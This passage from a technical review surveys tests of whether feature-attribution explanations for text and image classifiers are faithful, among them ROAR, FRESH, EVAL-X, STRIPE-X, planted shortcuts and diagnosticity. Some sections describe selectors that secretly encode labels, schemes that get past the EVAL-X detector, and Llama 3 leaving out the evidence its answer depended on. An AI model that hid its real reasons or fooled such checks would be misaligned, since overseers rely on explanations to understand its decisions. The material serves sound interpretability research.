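| Both adjectives | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

If the family contains only single deletions and the tolerance is 0.1, leave-one-out is faithful and Shapley values are not. The result reverses if the family contains all deletions and the tolerance is 0.5. Using shortened inputs that resemble the training data therefore removes one source of conflict between tests, but tests can still disagree because they use different deletions and tolerances.

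Guide Labs built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet the definition. Most language models learn to predict the next token. This one is a masked diffusion model: training draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask token with probability $t$, and teaches the model to restore the originals. With $M$ as the set of masked positions and $\mathbf{x}_t$ as the masked text, the loss is

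$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x^i \mid \mathbf{x}_t)\right]$$

Masked text is therefore normal input for the model, and the paper calls the mask token a "trained absence baseline". A token's score is the change in the output when the mask token replaces it. This is leave-one-out applied to inputs that resemble the training data.

The model's outputs can also be traced to concepts, such as a topic or a tone. Guide Labs labelled the training texts with concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the model's internal representation into known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder, so the score for any output token is exactly the sum of their contributions. Extra training losses tie the known concepts to their labels and discourage the model from sending everything through the remainder.

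The concept module caused a small loss in capability that stayed the same across experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The measures of interpretability improved with scale, but they concern concepts, such as how accurately the model predicts them and how much of its output passes through them. They don't show that scores for input tokens became more accurate. The exactness is also limited because the sum begins at the concept module, and the network that activates the concepts remains opaque. According to the paper, its guarantees cover specified attributions and not every part of the model.

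### Which model the explanation describes

Like FRESH, these training methods produce a second classifier, and the explanation describes that one instead of the classifier already in use. Hsia and colleagues object to retraining in general because the new model is "no longer the object of interest". The problem would remain even if the two classifiers agreed on whole texts. Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers trained from different random starting values and found that their top-ranked tokens differed although they predicted the same class, and training on fragments is a much larger change than new starting values.

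The objection is much weaker if the developer does the masked fine-tuning before deployment. Madsen and colleagues insist that the measured model and the deployed model should be the same, and masked fine-tuning allows this because it doesn't reduce accuracy on whole texts. A bank could deploy the retrained classifier and test explanations of its actual decisions. If a model is already in use, the bank has to either test it on shortened inputs unlike its training data or test a retrained substitute that has seen such inputs.

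FRESH presents the same choice in a more extreme form, since its final classifier receives only fragments. Of the retrained models, the masked fine-tuned classifier accepts fragments but still reads the whole text when it makes a decision, so it keeps its accuracy, but unselected words may still influence its prediction. Sufficient subset training is closer to select-and-predict, because the network selects a fragment and learns to reach the same prediction from it. As in the jointly trained designs, this rewards the network for choosing any tokens that make the prediction easy to recover.

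## When the choice of tokens gives away the label

A classifier can recover a prediction from tokens that contain no evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that selects only a full stop whenever it predicts "positive" and only a comma whenever it predicts "negative". A second classifier trained on those marks would learn the code and match the selector's accuracy. A fixed model that had never learned the code could not use it, but a retraining test trains a new model on inputs that contain it.

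### Removing features and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for image classifiers. The test scores every pixel of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the top-scoring share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution method, because the pixels that the method ranked highest were evidently important for classification.

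They retrain because a fixed network performs badly on altered images. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, an ordinary network's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, since a random tenth of the pixels contained enough information to classify most of the photographs.

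Under ROAR, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keep and retrain, in which the new network receives only the top-scoring pixels and higher accuracy is better. This test hardly distinguished the methods. The accuracy of a FRESH classifier is the same kind of measurement as keep and retrain, applied to text.

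### Recomputing the scores for text

Redundant evidence is a problem for ROAR because the retrained model can learn from "liked" after "great" is masked. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore made the test recursive in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Each time they mask another 10% of the tokens, they retrain the model and compute new scores. The later test by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also computes new scores after each round of masking, but it does not retrain the model each time.

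The score is the difference between the fall in performance and the fall under random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −14 with a BiLSTM and 57 with RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients was the best of three methods on IMDB film reviews (35) and the worst on a set of artificial reading exercises (−28). The paper concludes that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

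Recursion makes it harder to say which model the result describes. After the first round, the scores come from a series of retrained models instead of the original one. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say that the test evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

They also found that masking more tokens sometimes raised performance, which should be impossible if masking only removes information. They attribute this to the scores being computed for the correct label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive sentences, and the method ranks it highly only in those sentences. Masking then removes "and" from the positive sentences but leaves it in the negative ones, so any remaining "and" identifies a negative sentence.

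In a removal test, such a leak raises the new model's accuracy and makes the attribution method look worse than it is. When the new model trains on the kept tokens, the same kind of leak makes the method look better, because higher accuracy counts in its favour.

### Information in the data and use by the model

Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. But the drop shows only that the altered data contain less information about the label. The original model affects the result only by influencing which inputs are removed.

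*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses two fair coins to show that attributions can get the best possible ROAR score without containing any information about the model. The label always equals the first coin. Depending on the model under study, an attribution ranks the first coin highest in half of all cases and the second in the other half. ROAR removes the highest-ranked coin and trains a new classifier. The classifier can read the label off the first coin when the second is removed, but can only guess when the first is removed, so its accuracy averages 75%. If the attributions are processed so that the first coin always ranks highest, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score, even though the processed attributions are identical for every model.

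In the same example, if a badly trained model relies on the second coin, a faithful attribution ranks that coin first. ROAR then removes it, and the new classifier reaches 100% accuracy by learning from the first coin. The faithful attribution gets the worst possible score because the model it describes is bad.

Something similar happens with real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet when Song and colleagues blurred maps, ROAR scores improved in 74 of 81 comparisons with one way of blurring and in 76 with another. Removing compact regions seems to improve ROAR scores. On photographs of birds, removing a random rectangle covering half the image reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, while removing the same number of randomly scattered pixels left it at 71%.

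### Selectors that learn a code

In select-and-predict models, joint training can produce an unintended code between the selector and the predictor. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing design, to classify handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position for the predictor.

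This is the best solution under the usual training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that an optimal selector never needs more than one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature. They also prove that an optimal selector leaves out control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. In their example of a patient with chest pain, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if the level is normal. A selector can read the troponin level and pass on only the appropriate image.

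To detect codes, they developed EVAL-X, which trains one evaluator model on inputs with random features masked, so that it learns to predict the label from any subset of features. The evaluator then predicts the label from each rationale. Because the training masks were random, it could not learn a selector's code. Its accuracy on the single pixels that L2X selected was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

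Their own select-and-predict method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8%, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. In artificial data with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

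### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these observations into a definition. Let $v$ be a set of selected inputs and $x_v = u$ the values they have. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses exactly that set, and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some rationales that really occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v = u,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = u)$$

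where $q$ is the probability distribution of the data and $y$ the label. The right-hand side is the chance of a label given the values shown. The left-hand side adds the fact that the selector chose to show them. If that fact changes the probabilities, the choice itself carries information about the label.

Their main example has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each a fair coin with values 0 and 1. The label copies $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, with 90% reliability in each case. A selector reads $c$ and shows only the coin that the label copies.

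Suppose it shows $a = 1$. Across all the data, half the cases with $a = 1$ have $c = 1$, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half, the label copies $b$ and is 1 with probability 0.5. The value $a = 1$ therefore supports the label 1 with a probability of only

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

But the selector shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, so the label is 1 in 90% of the rationales that show $a = 1$. A classifier trained on the rationales reaches 90% accuracy, even though the rationales never show $c$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, changing $c$ from 1 to 0 switches the rationale from "$a = 1$" to "$b = 0$" and the likely label from 1 to 0, and a reader can't see why either changed.

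The code is also hard to find by looking at positions. Whether the selector shows $a$ or $b$ depends only on $c$, and $c$ by itself is unrelated to the label, so a classifier trained on the positions without the values would score 50%. Such a classifier would expose a cruder selector, also from Puli and colleagues, that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely.

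The definition also covers selectors that infer the label from some words but show others. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector might use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then show "terrible", which is more strongly associated with bad reviews but doesn't describe the film.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if no encoding rationale can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding rationale scores above every encoding one. A weak detector is useful only to someone who can find the best rationale, whereas a strong detector would also help in choosing between two imperfect ones.

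The table lists several scores for the three coins. EVAL-X here is the average logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to the correct label. Values closer to 0 are better, and an evaluator that always answers 50% scores −0.69.

| What the rationale shows | Encodes? | Accuracy, trained on shown inputs | Accuracy, trained on the rest | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that the label copies | Yes | 90% | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
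| That coin and $c$ | No | 90% | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always $a$ | No | 70% | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | 50% | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR corresponds to the column for training on the rest, where lower is better. The first rationale hides $c$ but ties for the best score, because the other two coins are useless for predicting the label once the copied coin is removed. ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector.

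EVAL-X is a weak detector. It gives its best score to the rationale that also shows $c$, and Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, no encoding rationale can reach the optimum. But it is not a strong detector, because the encoding rationale scores higher than always showing $a$ or always showing $c$. If a rationale may contain only one input, the encoding rationale gets the best score.

This limits REAL-X as well, because it trains its selector against the same kind of evaluator. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one input, its selections matched the encoding rationale on at least 80% of the artificial data. On composite pictures of cats and dogs, where colour determined which animal set the label, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and never the colour. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent encoding, but it does so only when the rationale has room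 for the control-flow feature.

STRIPE-X adds a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)$$

The last term is the average mutual information between the choice of inputs and the label, given the values shown. It is zero exactly when the rationale does not encode. For the coins it is about 0.10, and Puli and colleagues give it a weight of 20, which lowers the encoding rationale's score by about 2. With two equally common labels, a non-encoding rationale cannot score below −0.69, so a lower score indicates encoding.

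STRIPE-X is provably a strong detector if $\alpha$ is large enough, but how large depends on the rationale. For the coins, anything above 2.5 is enough. A rationale that encodes only slightly requires a much larger $\alpha$, and no fixed value, including 20, is enough for all rationales. In practice, researchers have to estimate the penalty with trained models, and a large $\alpha$ magnifies any error in the estimate for a rationale that does not encode.

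Puli and colleagues also tested a language model's own explanations. They gave Llama 3 invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to classify the sentiment and list every word it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that encoding can occur without a selector trained to do it.

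### Two ways to score FRESH

Puli and colleagues report that FRESH, like ROAR, is not a weak detector. But their version of FRESH deletes the selected tokens and predicts the label from the remaining tokens, as ROAR does after masking. Jain and colleagues, who designed FRESH, train the final classifier on the selected tokens instead. The published proof therefore doesn't cover FRESH as its designers use it.

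The conclusion still holds for the original version. In the table, training on the shown inputs gives the encoding rationale 90% accuracy, the highest any classifier can reach with all three coins. An encoding rationale again ties for the best score, so accuracy on kept tokens also fails to qualify as a weak detector.

FRESH as Jain and colleagues use it can reward cruder codes that the version in the proof would penalise. The version in the proof trains a classifier on the leftover inputs. In the height and hair colour example, these still include all the patient's symptoms, so the classifier does well and the rationale gets a bad score. The cat and dog pictures support this, since ROAR gave its lowest score to the rationale that encoded the label by position. Jain and colleagues train the classifier on the kept inputs instead, so it learns that height means pneumonia and the rationale gets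 a perfect score.

FRESH trains its selector separately, which removes the incentive to develop a code, but encoding can occur without one. Puli and colleagues construct an attention-based model in which a third input determines whether the attention goes to the first or the second. Selecting the input with the most attention then leaves out the third, just as the selector leaves out $c$.

Common attribution methods can also leak the class for which they compute the scores. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out that SHAP and LIME give low scores to features that count against that class, so a top-k selection omits them. In their example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. They prove that if the scores are for the true label, the selected features can predict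 it better than the full input does. If the scores are for the model's predicted class, this can't happen on average, but the selected features can still make that class look more likely than it is.

Leaks of this kind could account for part of DeepLift's lead inside FRESH.

### How to get past EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues proposed reporting the evaluator's accuracy and treating a sharp fall from the original model's accuracy as a sign of encoding. The three-coin example shows a weakness in this test. Given $a = 1$, the evaluator assigns label 1 a probability of only 70%, but it still predicts label 1, and that prediction is right in 90% of the cases in which the selector shows $a = 1$. Its accuracy equals that of a classifier trained on the rationales, so there is no fall to detect. The only sign of encoding is that the evaluator is right more often than its probabilities imply.

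Hsia and colleagues exploited accuracy scores of this kind with two simple schemes for long film reviews. Both schemes use a classifier's prediction but no other information about the classifier. They counted a scheme as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the classifier's 92.5%.

Their first scheme lists the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted class, judged by word counts in the training data. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten words, which is within the limit, and 92.4% with 100 words. The second scheme queries the evaluator and picks any single token for which it outputs the desired class. This can match the original accuracy exactly, but it requires access to the evaluator. To approximate it without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes,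 which reached 91.0% with 100 tokens.

These results are consistent with the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector. The proof concerns the optimum of the probability score under a perfectly trained evaluator, while the schemes achieve high accuracy with an ordinary one. Hsia and colleagues also define encoding differently. In their definition, a rationale encodes if someone could produce it from the predicted label alone. Words typical of positive reviews may well be evidence that a review is positive, but the scheme would list the same words even if the classifier had relied on an exclamation mark instead.

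### Unfaithful or only uninformative?

FRESH's guarantee still holds when the choice of tokens encodes the label, since the final classifier in the coin example uses only the coin it receives. The rationale is faithful to that classifier but can be uninformative to a person who doesn't know the code and so can't learn anything about a film from a comma.

If faithfulness requires showing what the output depends on, the same rationale is unfaithful to the system as a whole, because changing $c$ can reverse the prediction and $c$ is not in the rationale. Puli and colleagues make a narrower claim, that encoding rationales are unfaithful to the process that produces the explanation. Their penalty makes part of the predict-select-predict objection measurable by quantifying how much the selector's choice reveals.

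A rationale that doesn't encode isn't necessarily faithful, or even useful. A selector that always shows $c$ does not encode, and STRIPE-X ranks it far above the selector that shows the copied coin. But someone guessing the label would do better with the copied coin, which is right 90% of the time, than with $c$, which is right half the time.

None of these scores shows which inputs a given full-text model used. Puli and colleagues note that researchers can replace the true labels with the model's own predictions, so that the scores measure information about the model's output. This comes closer to identifying the inputs the model used, but it can still fail. Suppose the data include a fourth coin, $d$, that always matches $a$, and a trained model uses $a$ and ignores $d$. Replacing $a$ with $d$ in every rationale would leave every score in the table unchanged. An erasure test could distinguish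 them, because changing $d$ would not affect the model's output.

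## Testing the tests

An erasure test can distinguish the coin that a model uses from its twin. But we know this result is right only because we specified which coin the model uses, which we can't do for a classifier trained on film reviews. To decide which faithfulness tests to trust, researchers have built cases where they know part of the right answer, checked whether tests score real explanations higher than random ones, and measured how much the tests agree with each other.

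### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built training data for which part of the correct explanation was known in advance. They inserted special tokens, absent from the original dataset, into copies of ordinary texts and labeled the copies by those tokens, whatever the text said. In the simplest version, #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1. In a harder version, called a token in context, #0 or #1 counts only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair version, #0 and #1 both appear and their order decides the label.

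A model could still ignore the shortcut, so the researchers tested the models on texts that all contained one. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. Since nothing else in those texts predicts the label, the planted tokens must have determined the output, and a good attribution method should rank them first. The researchers measured each method's precision, which is the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. They counted the top one or two tokens, depending on the length of the shortcut.

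The table shows precision on sentences from film reviews. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one for each entry in its embedding. The methods in the first two rows differ only in how they turn that list into a score.

| Method | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, token in context | BiLSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
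| Gradient, length of the list | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the list | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best attribution method depends on both the model and the planted shortcut. The length of the gradient was the best choice for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but on the BiLSTM it usually found only one of the two planted tokens. On the BiLSTM, integrated gradients did better than input times gradient on the token-in-context shortcut but worse on the ordered-pair shortcut. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small gaps would be weak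 evidence, but the gaps here are large.

### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also made the original labels useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original input predicts the new label. They then alter the inputs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph in one class. A classifier that does much better than chance must be using the watermark or its absence. Their measure is the share of the total attribution that falls on the set $F$ of altered features:

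$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect classifier, the share should be close to 1. The set has to include the place where a watermark would have been, because a model can classify a photograph based on the watermark's absence.

In one test, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using five kinds of image alteration. SHAP did best of five attribution methods. On average, it put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. SHAP's success varied a lot with the kind of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence.

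For text, they changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. A BiLSTM with an attention layer was over 97% accurate, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. One possible reason is that a BiLSTM mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the vector for "beer" may encode that "the" came before it. Even so, someone who used the attention weights to see which words mattered would be misled.

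Select-and-predict models did better. Those using HardKuma or Lei and colleagues' design selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one HardKuma model that tended to select the first few words of each review. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles match the label in only one half of each review. The models, especially those using Lei and colleagues' design, also selected articles from the other half. These rationales correctly show which words the predictor received, but they suggest that articles unrelated to the label influenced it.

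### Mistakes that a select-and-predict model exposes

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested post-hoc methods without planting anything. They trained Lei and colleagues' design, which selects words from a text and predicts from those, to predict beer ratings between 0 and 1, then applied the methods to the whole system. The predictor never receives the unselected words, so a method that ranks one of them first has apparently made a mistake.

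The exception is encoding, which they call a handshake. Suppose the selector passes on only "very" when it finds "very good", and the predictor has learned to output 1 for "very". Then "good" affected the output although the predictor never received it. To exclude such cases, they ran the selector again on the selected words alone and kept the review only if it chose all of them again. Here it would select nothing from "very", so the review would be excluded. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal from the selection changes the rating by 0.1 or more.

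| Aspect of the beer | Method | Unselected word ranked first | Unselected word ranked above a clearly relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.2% | 24.4% |
| | SHAP | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| | L2X | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| | SHAP | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| | L2X | 13.0% | 31.6% |
| Palate | LIME | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| | L2X | 12.8% | 29.8% |

SHAP scored best in five of the six comparisons. L2X did poorly even though it is the only one of the three designed to find a small sufficient set of words. It needs the number of words set in advance, and the researchers used the number that people had highlighted (23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects), which was more than the model itself selected.

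A third measure counts the unselected words ranked above a relevant one. On palate, the paper reports an average of 3.5 words for LIME and 9.25 for SHAP, which appears to favour LIME, but at least one of its figures for SHAP must be wrong. SHAP made such errors in only 9.2% of those reviews, so an average of 9.25 would imply a standard deviation of at least 29, and the paper gives 9.7.

Only about 12% to 23% of the reviews pass the filter. Passing it proves slightly less than Camburu and colleagues conclude. Removing all the unselected words together leaves the rating unchanged, but removing just one might not, since two words can cancel each other's effect on the selector. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with LIME and SHAP, which average over many altered copies of a text. The selector may ignore a word in the original but select it in some of those copies, so a high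 score for that word can correctly reflect its effect across the copies, which this test doesn't measure.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

Kamp and colleagues assigned labels at random instead of planting a feature, so no position in a string predicts its label. Over many strings, an unbiased attribution method should rank each of the 20 positions first equally often. They measured bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the actual distribution of top-ranked positions and an even one, which ranges from 0 (no bias) to 1. They combined ten training runs for each model. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16.

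In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method with the strongest position bias also differed most from the other methods. The researchers cautiously suggest that an outlier is more likely to be unreliable. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even distribution, a method far from even is also far from them.

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether two erasure tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, detect the bias. Scores on both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, so neither test distinguished the gradient from the other methods. They conclude that the tests can't detect this kind of bias when a model has failed to learn its task. The near-zero scores could also be considered correct, because deleting parts of the input hardly changes the output of a model that has not learned its task.

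The plain gradient therefore looks like the most biased method here, although one version of it was the most precise on BERT with planted shortcuts. Both results can hold, because a method may reliably find a decisive token when there is one and favor the first position when there isn't.

### From planted features to learned ones

A developer looking for unknown shortcuts needs a method that works on features the model learned without anyone planting them. Planted tokens are easier to detect because they are unmistakable, they completely determine the label, and no other word can substitute for them. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that these may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

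The planted answer is clear partly because different meanings of faithfulness agree there. If #1 alone decides the output, then the output depends on #1, #1 is sufficient to produce it, and someone who knows about #1 can predict the model's behaviour. A method that misses #1 fails under all three meanings. In a review with both "superb" and "moving", the three meanings give different answers, and testing with a planted shortcut can't show which one a test should use.

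The known answer also becomes less precise once natural features help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues varied $r$ between 0.5 and 1 and calculated the share that Shapley values would assign to the planted feature, with accuracy as the payoff. For a nearly perfect classifier, this share is at least $1.5 - r$. It must therefore be 1 at $r = 0.5$, but can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1 at $r = 0.8$, and from 0.5 to 1 at $r = 1$, where the original labels are intact. As $r$ increased, SHAP's attribution to the planted feature fell as expected for watermarks, but did not clearly fall for the other alterations.

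The best evidence on whether results carry over comes from a second experiment by Kamp and colleagues. They trained the same two models to recognise causal language, such as "because", in texts made of three sentences. Each set of three sentences appeared in all six orders, so no position should have attracted more than a third of the top-ranked words. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's explanations again favoured the end of the text, and ModernBERT again showed less position bias overall. But the ranking of methods changed. The plain gradient was no longer the outlier, and the most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT.

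Before explaining the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training another model that must use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it. This test can rule a method out, but it can't establish that the method will find a subtler feature. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend the length of the gradient only to people who use BERT and suspect that the model relies on a simple combination of tokens.

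### Telling real explanations from random ones

All these studies grade attribution methods. To grade the tests themselves, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_T v$ that test $T$ scores it as more faithful, then

$$D(T) = P(u \succ_T v \mid u \succ v)$$

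Computing this requires pairs in which the better explanation is already known. Chan and colleagues assumed that an attribution method nearly always beats random numbers. For each pair, they drew a text at random and scored its tokens with one of six methods: LIME, leave-one-out, two versions of the gradient, and two versions of integrated gradients. For the other explanation, they gave each token a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using BERT and a convolutional network on film-review sentences, long film reviews and news topics. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

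| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs of the model per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens to flip the decision | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Flip after deleting the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

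Monotonicity adds tokens back from the least to the most important and correlates their scores with the model's probability at each step. The figures in the last row are very low because deleting one token seldom changes the class, which produces ties, and ties count as failures.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main reason to prefer these two over monotonicity is that they require less computation, since monotonicity ranked first in three of the six combinations and comprehensiveness in the other three.

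Diagnosticity's weakness is its assumption that an attribution method's scores are more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the error in the measured diagnosticity is below $\varepsilon$. But nobody has measured $\varepsilon$. The top three tests are within four percentage points of each other on both architectures, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 could be enough to reorder them. Two results suggest that $\varepsilon$ isn't tiny. The averaged gradient, one of the six methods, found fewer than half of the planted tokens on BERT. For images, Hooker and colleagues found two gradient-based methods no better than random under ROAR. If a method does worse than random on some texts, a test that correctly detects this gets a lower diagnosticity score.

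Rejecting random scores is also a weak requirement. The disputed tests have to rank real methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, and a test can reject random scores reliably but get that ranking wrong. A test's diagnosticity varies with the model and dataset. For comprehensiveness, it ranged from 71% to 82% across the six combinations.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, drop the assumption, though only for explanations written by language models. They edit a model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because it takes her for a researcher, and the other because it takes her for a lawyer. Each explanation is then faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. They evaluated seven tests on four tasks with two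 models, and no test did significantly better than chance in all eight cases. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, did significantly better than chance in five.

This method assumes that the edits work. On one task, a model edited to have new beliefs about capital cities assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one less than half the time. Low scores on that task may therefore be due more to failed edits than to bad tests.

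### What agreement between tests can show

Researchers can check whether tests are consistent even when the correct answers are unknown. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) took this idea from psychology, where reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a test to be valid. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, they used one network that classifies small photographs, four attribution methods, and an edge detector that traces outlines without using the network.

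First they checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on different photographs. Their statistic, Krippendorff's $\alpha$, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, so average scores are a poor guide to which method will do best on a new photograph. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) likewise treats identical rankings across images as the ideal. But different methods may be more faithful on different images, in which case even a perfect test would have a low $\alpha$.

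They then compared tests with each other. For the same attribution method, results from single-pixel deletion and cumulative deletion, which removes the most relevant pixels one after another, correlated across images at 0.00 to 0.34. Random error lowers such correlations. If two tests measure the same property but error makes up 60% of the variation in each, their expected correlation is only 0.4. As a rough benchmark, two versions of the cumulative test, one filling deleted pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours, correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. The choice of filling therefore matters, but it probably doesn't account for all of the gap between single-pixel and cumulative deletion.

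The most damaging result comes from a test that deletes the least relevant pixels first, so a slower fall in the output is better. The test ranked the edge detector and one other method highest and input times gradient lowest, roughly the reverse of the ranking when the most relevant pixels are deleted first. An edge detector can't be faithful to a network it never uses, except by luck. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and filling these with the average colour removes little information. Including a known bad explanation made it possible to tell which test was faulty, which the low correlation alone could not have shown. They stress that their figures come from one model and show only that such tests can be unreliable.

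Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found little agreement on tables of data among three tests:

- The first disturbs the top k features and measures the change in output.
- The second disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance.
- The third measures how closely a set of explanations resembles those of other methods.

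They also ran the tests on sets of explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They started with the exact contributions in a linear model, then shuffled a growing share of the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong input. A sound test should give steadily worse scores as that share grows, but only the second test did. The third test's scores barely changed until half the explanations were wrong, and the first test's scores rose and fell. In another experiment with the first test, one version of integrated gradients ranked below random scores, and the version that ranked best changed twice as k increased.

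So at least part of the disagreement comes from bad tests rather than rival ideas of faithfulness. The third test was already doubtful because it rewards agreement with the majority, so it will favour a poor method if most of the methods are poor.

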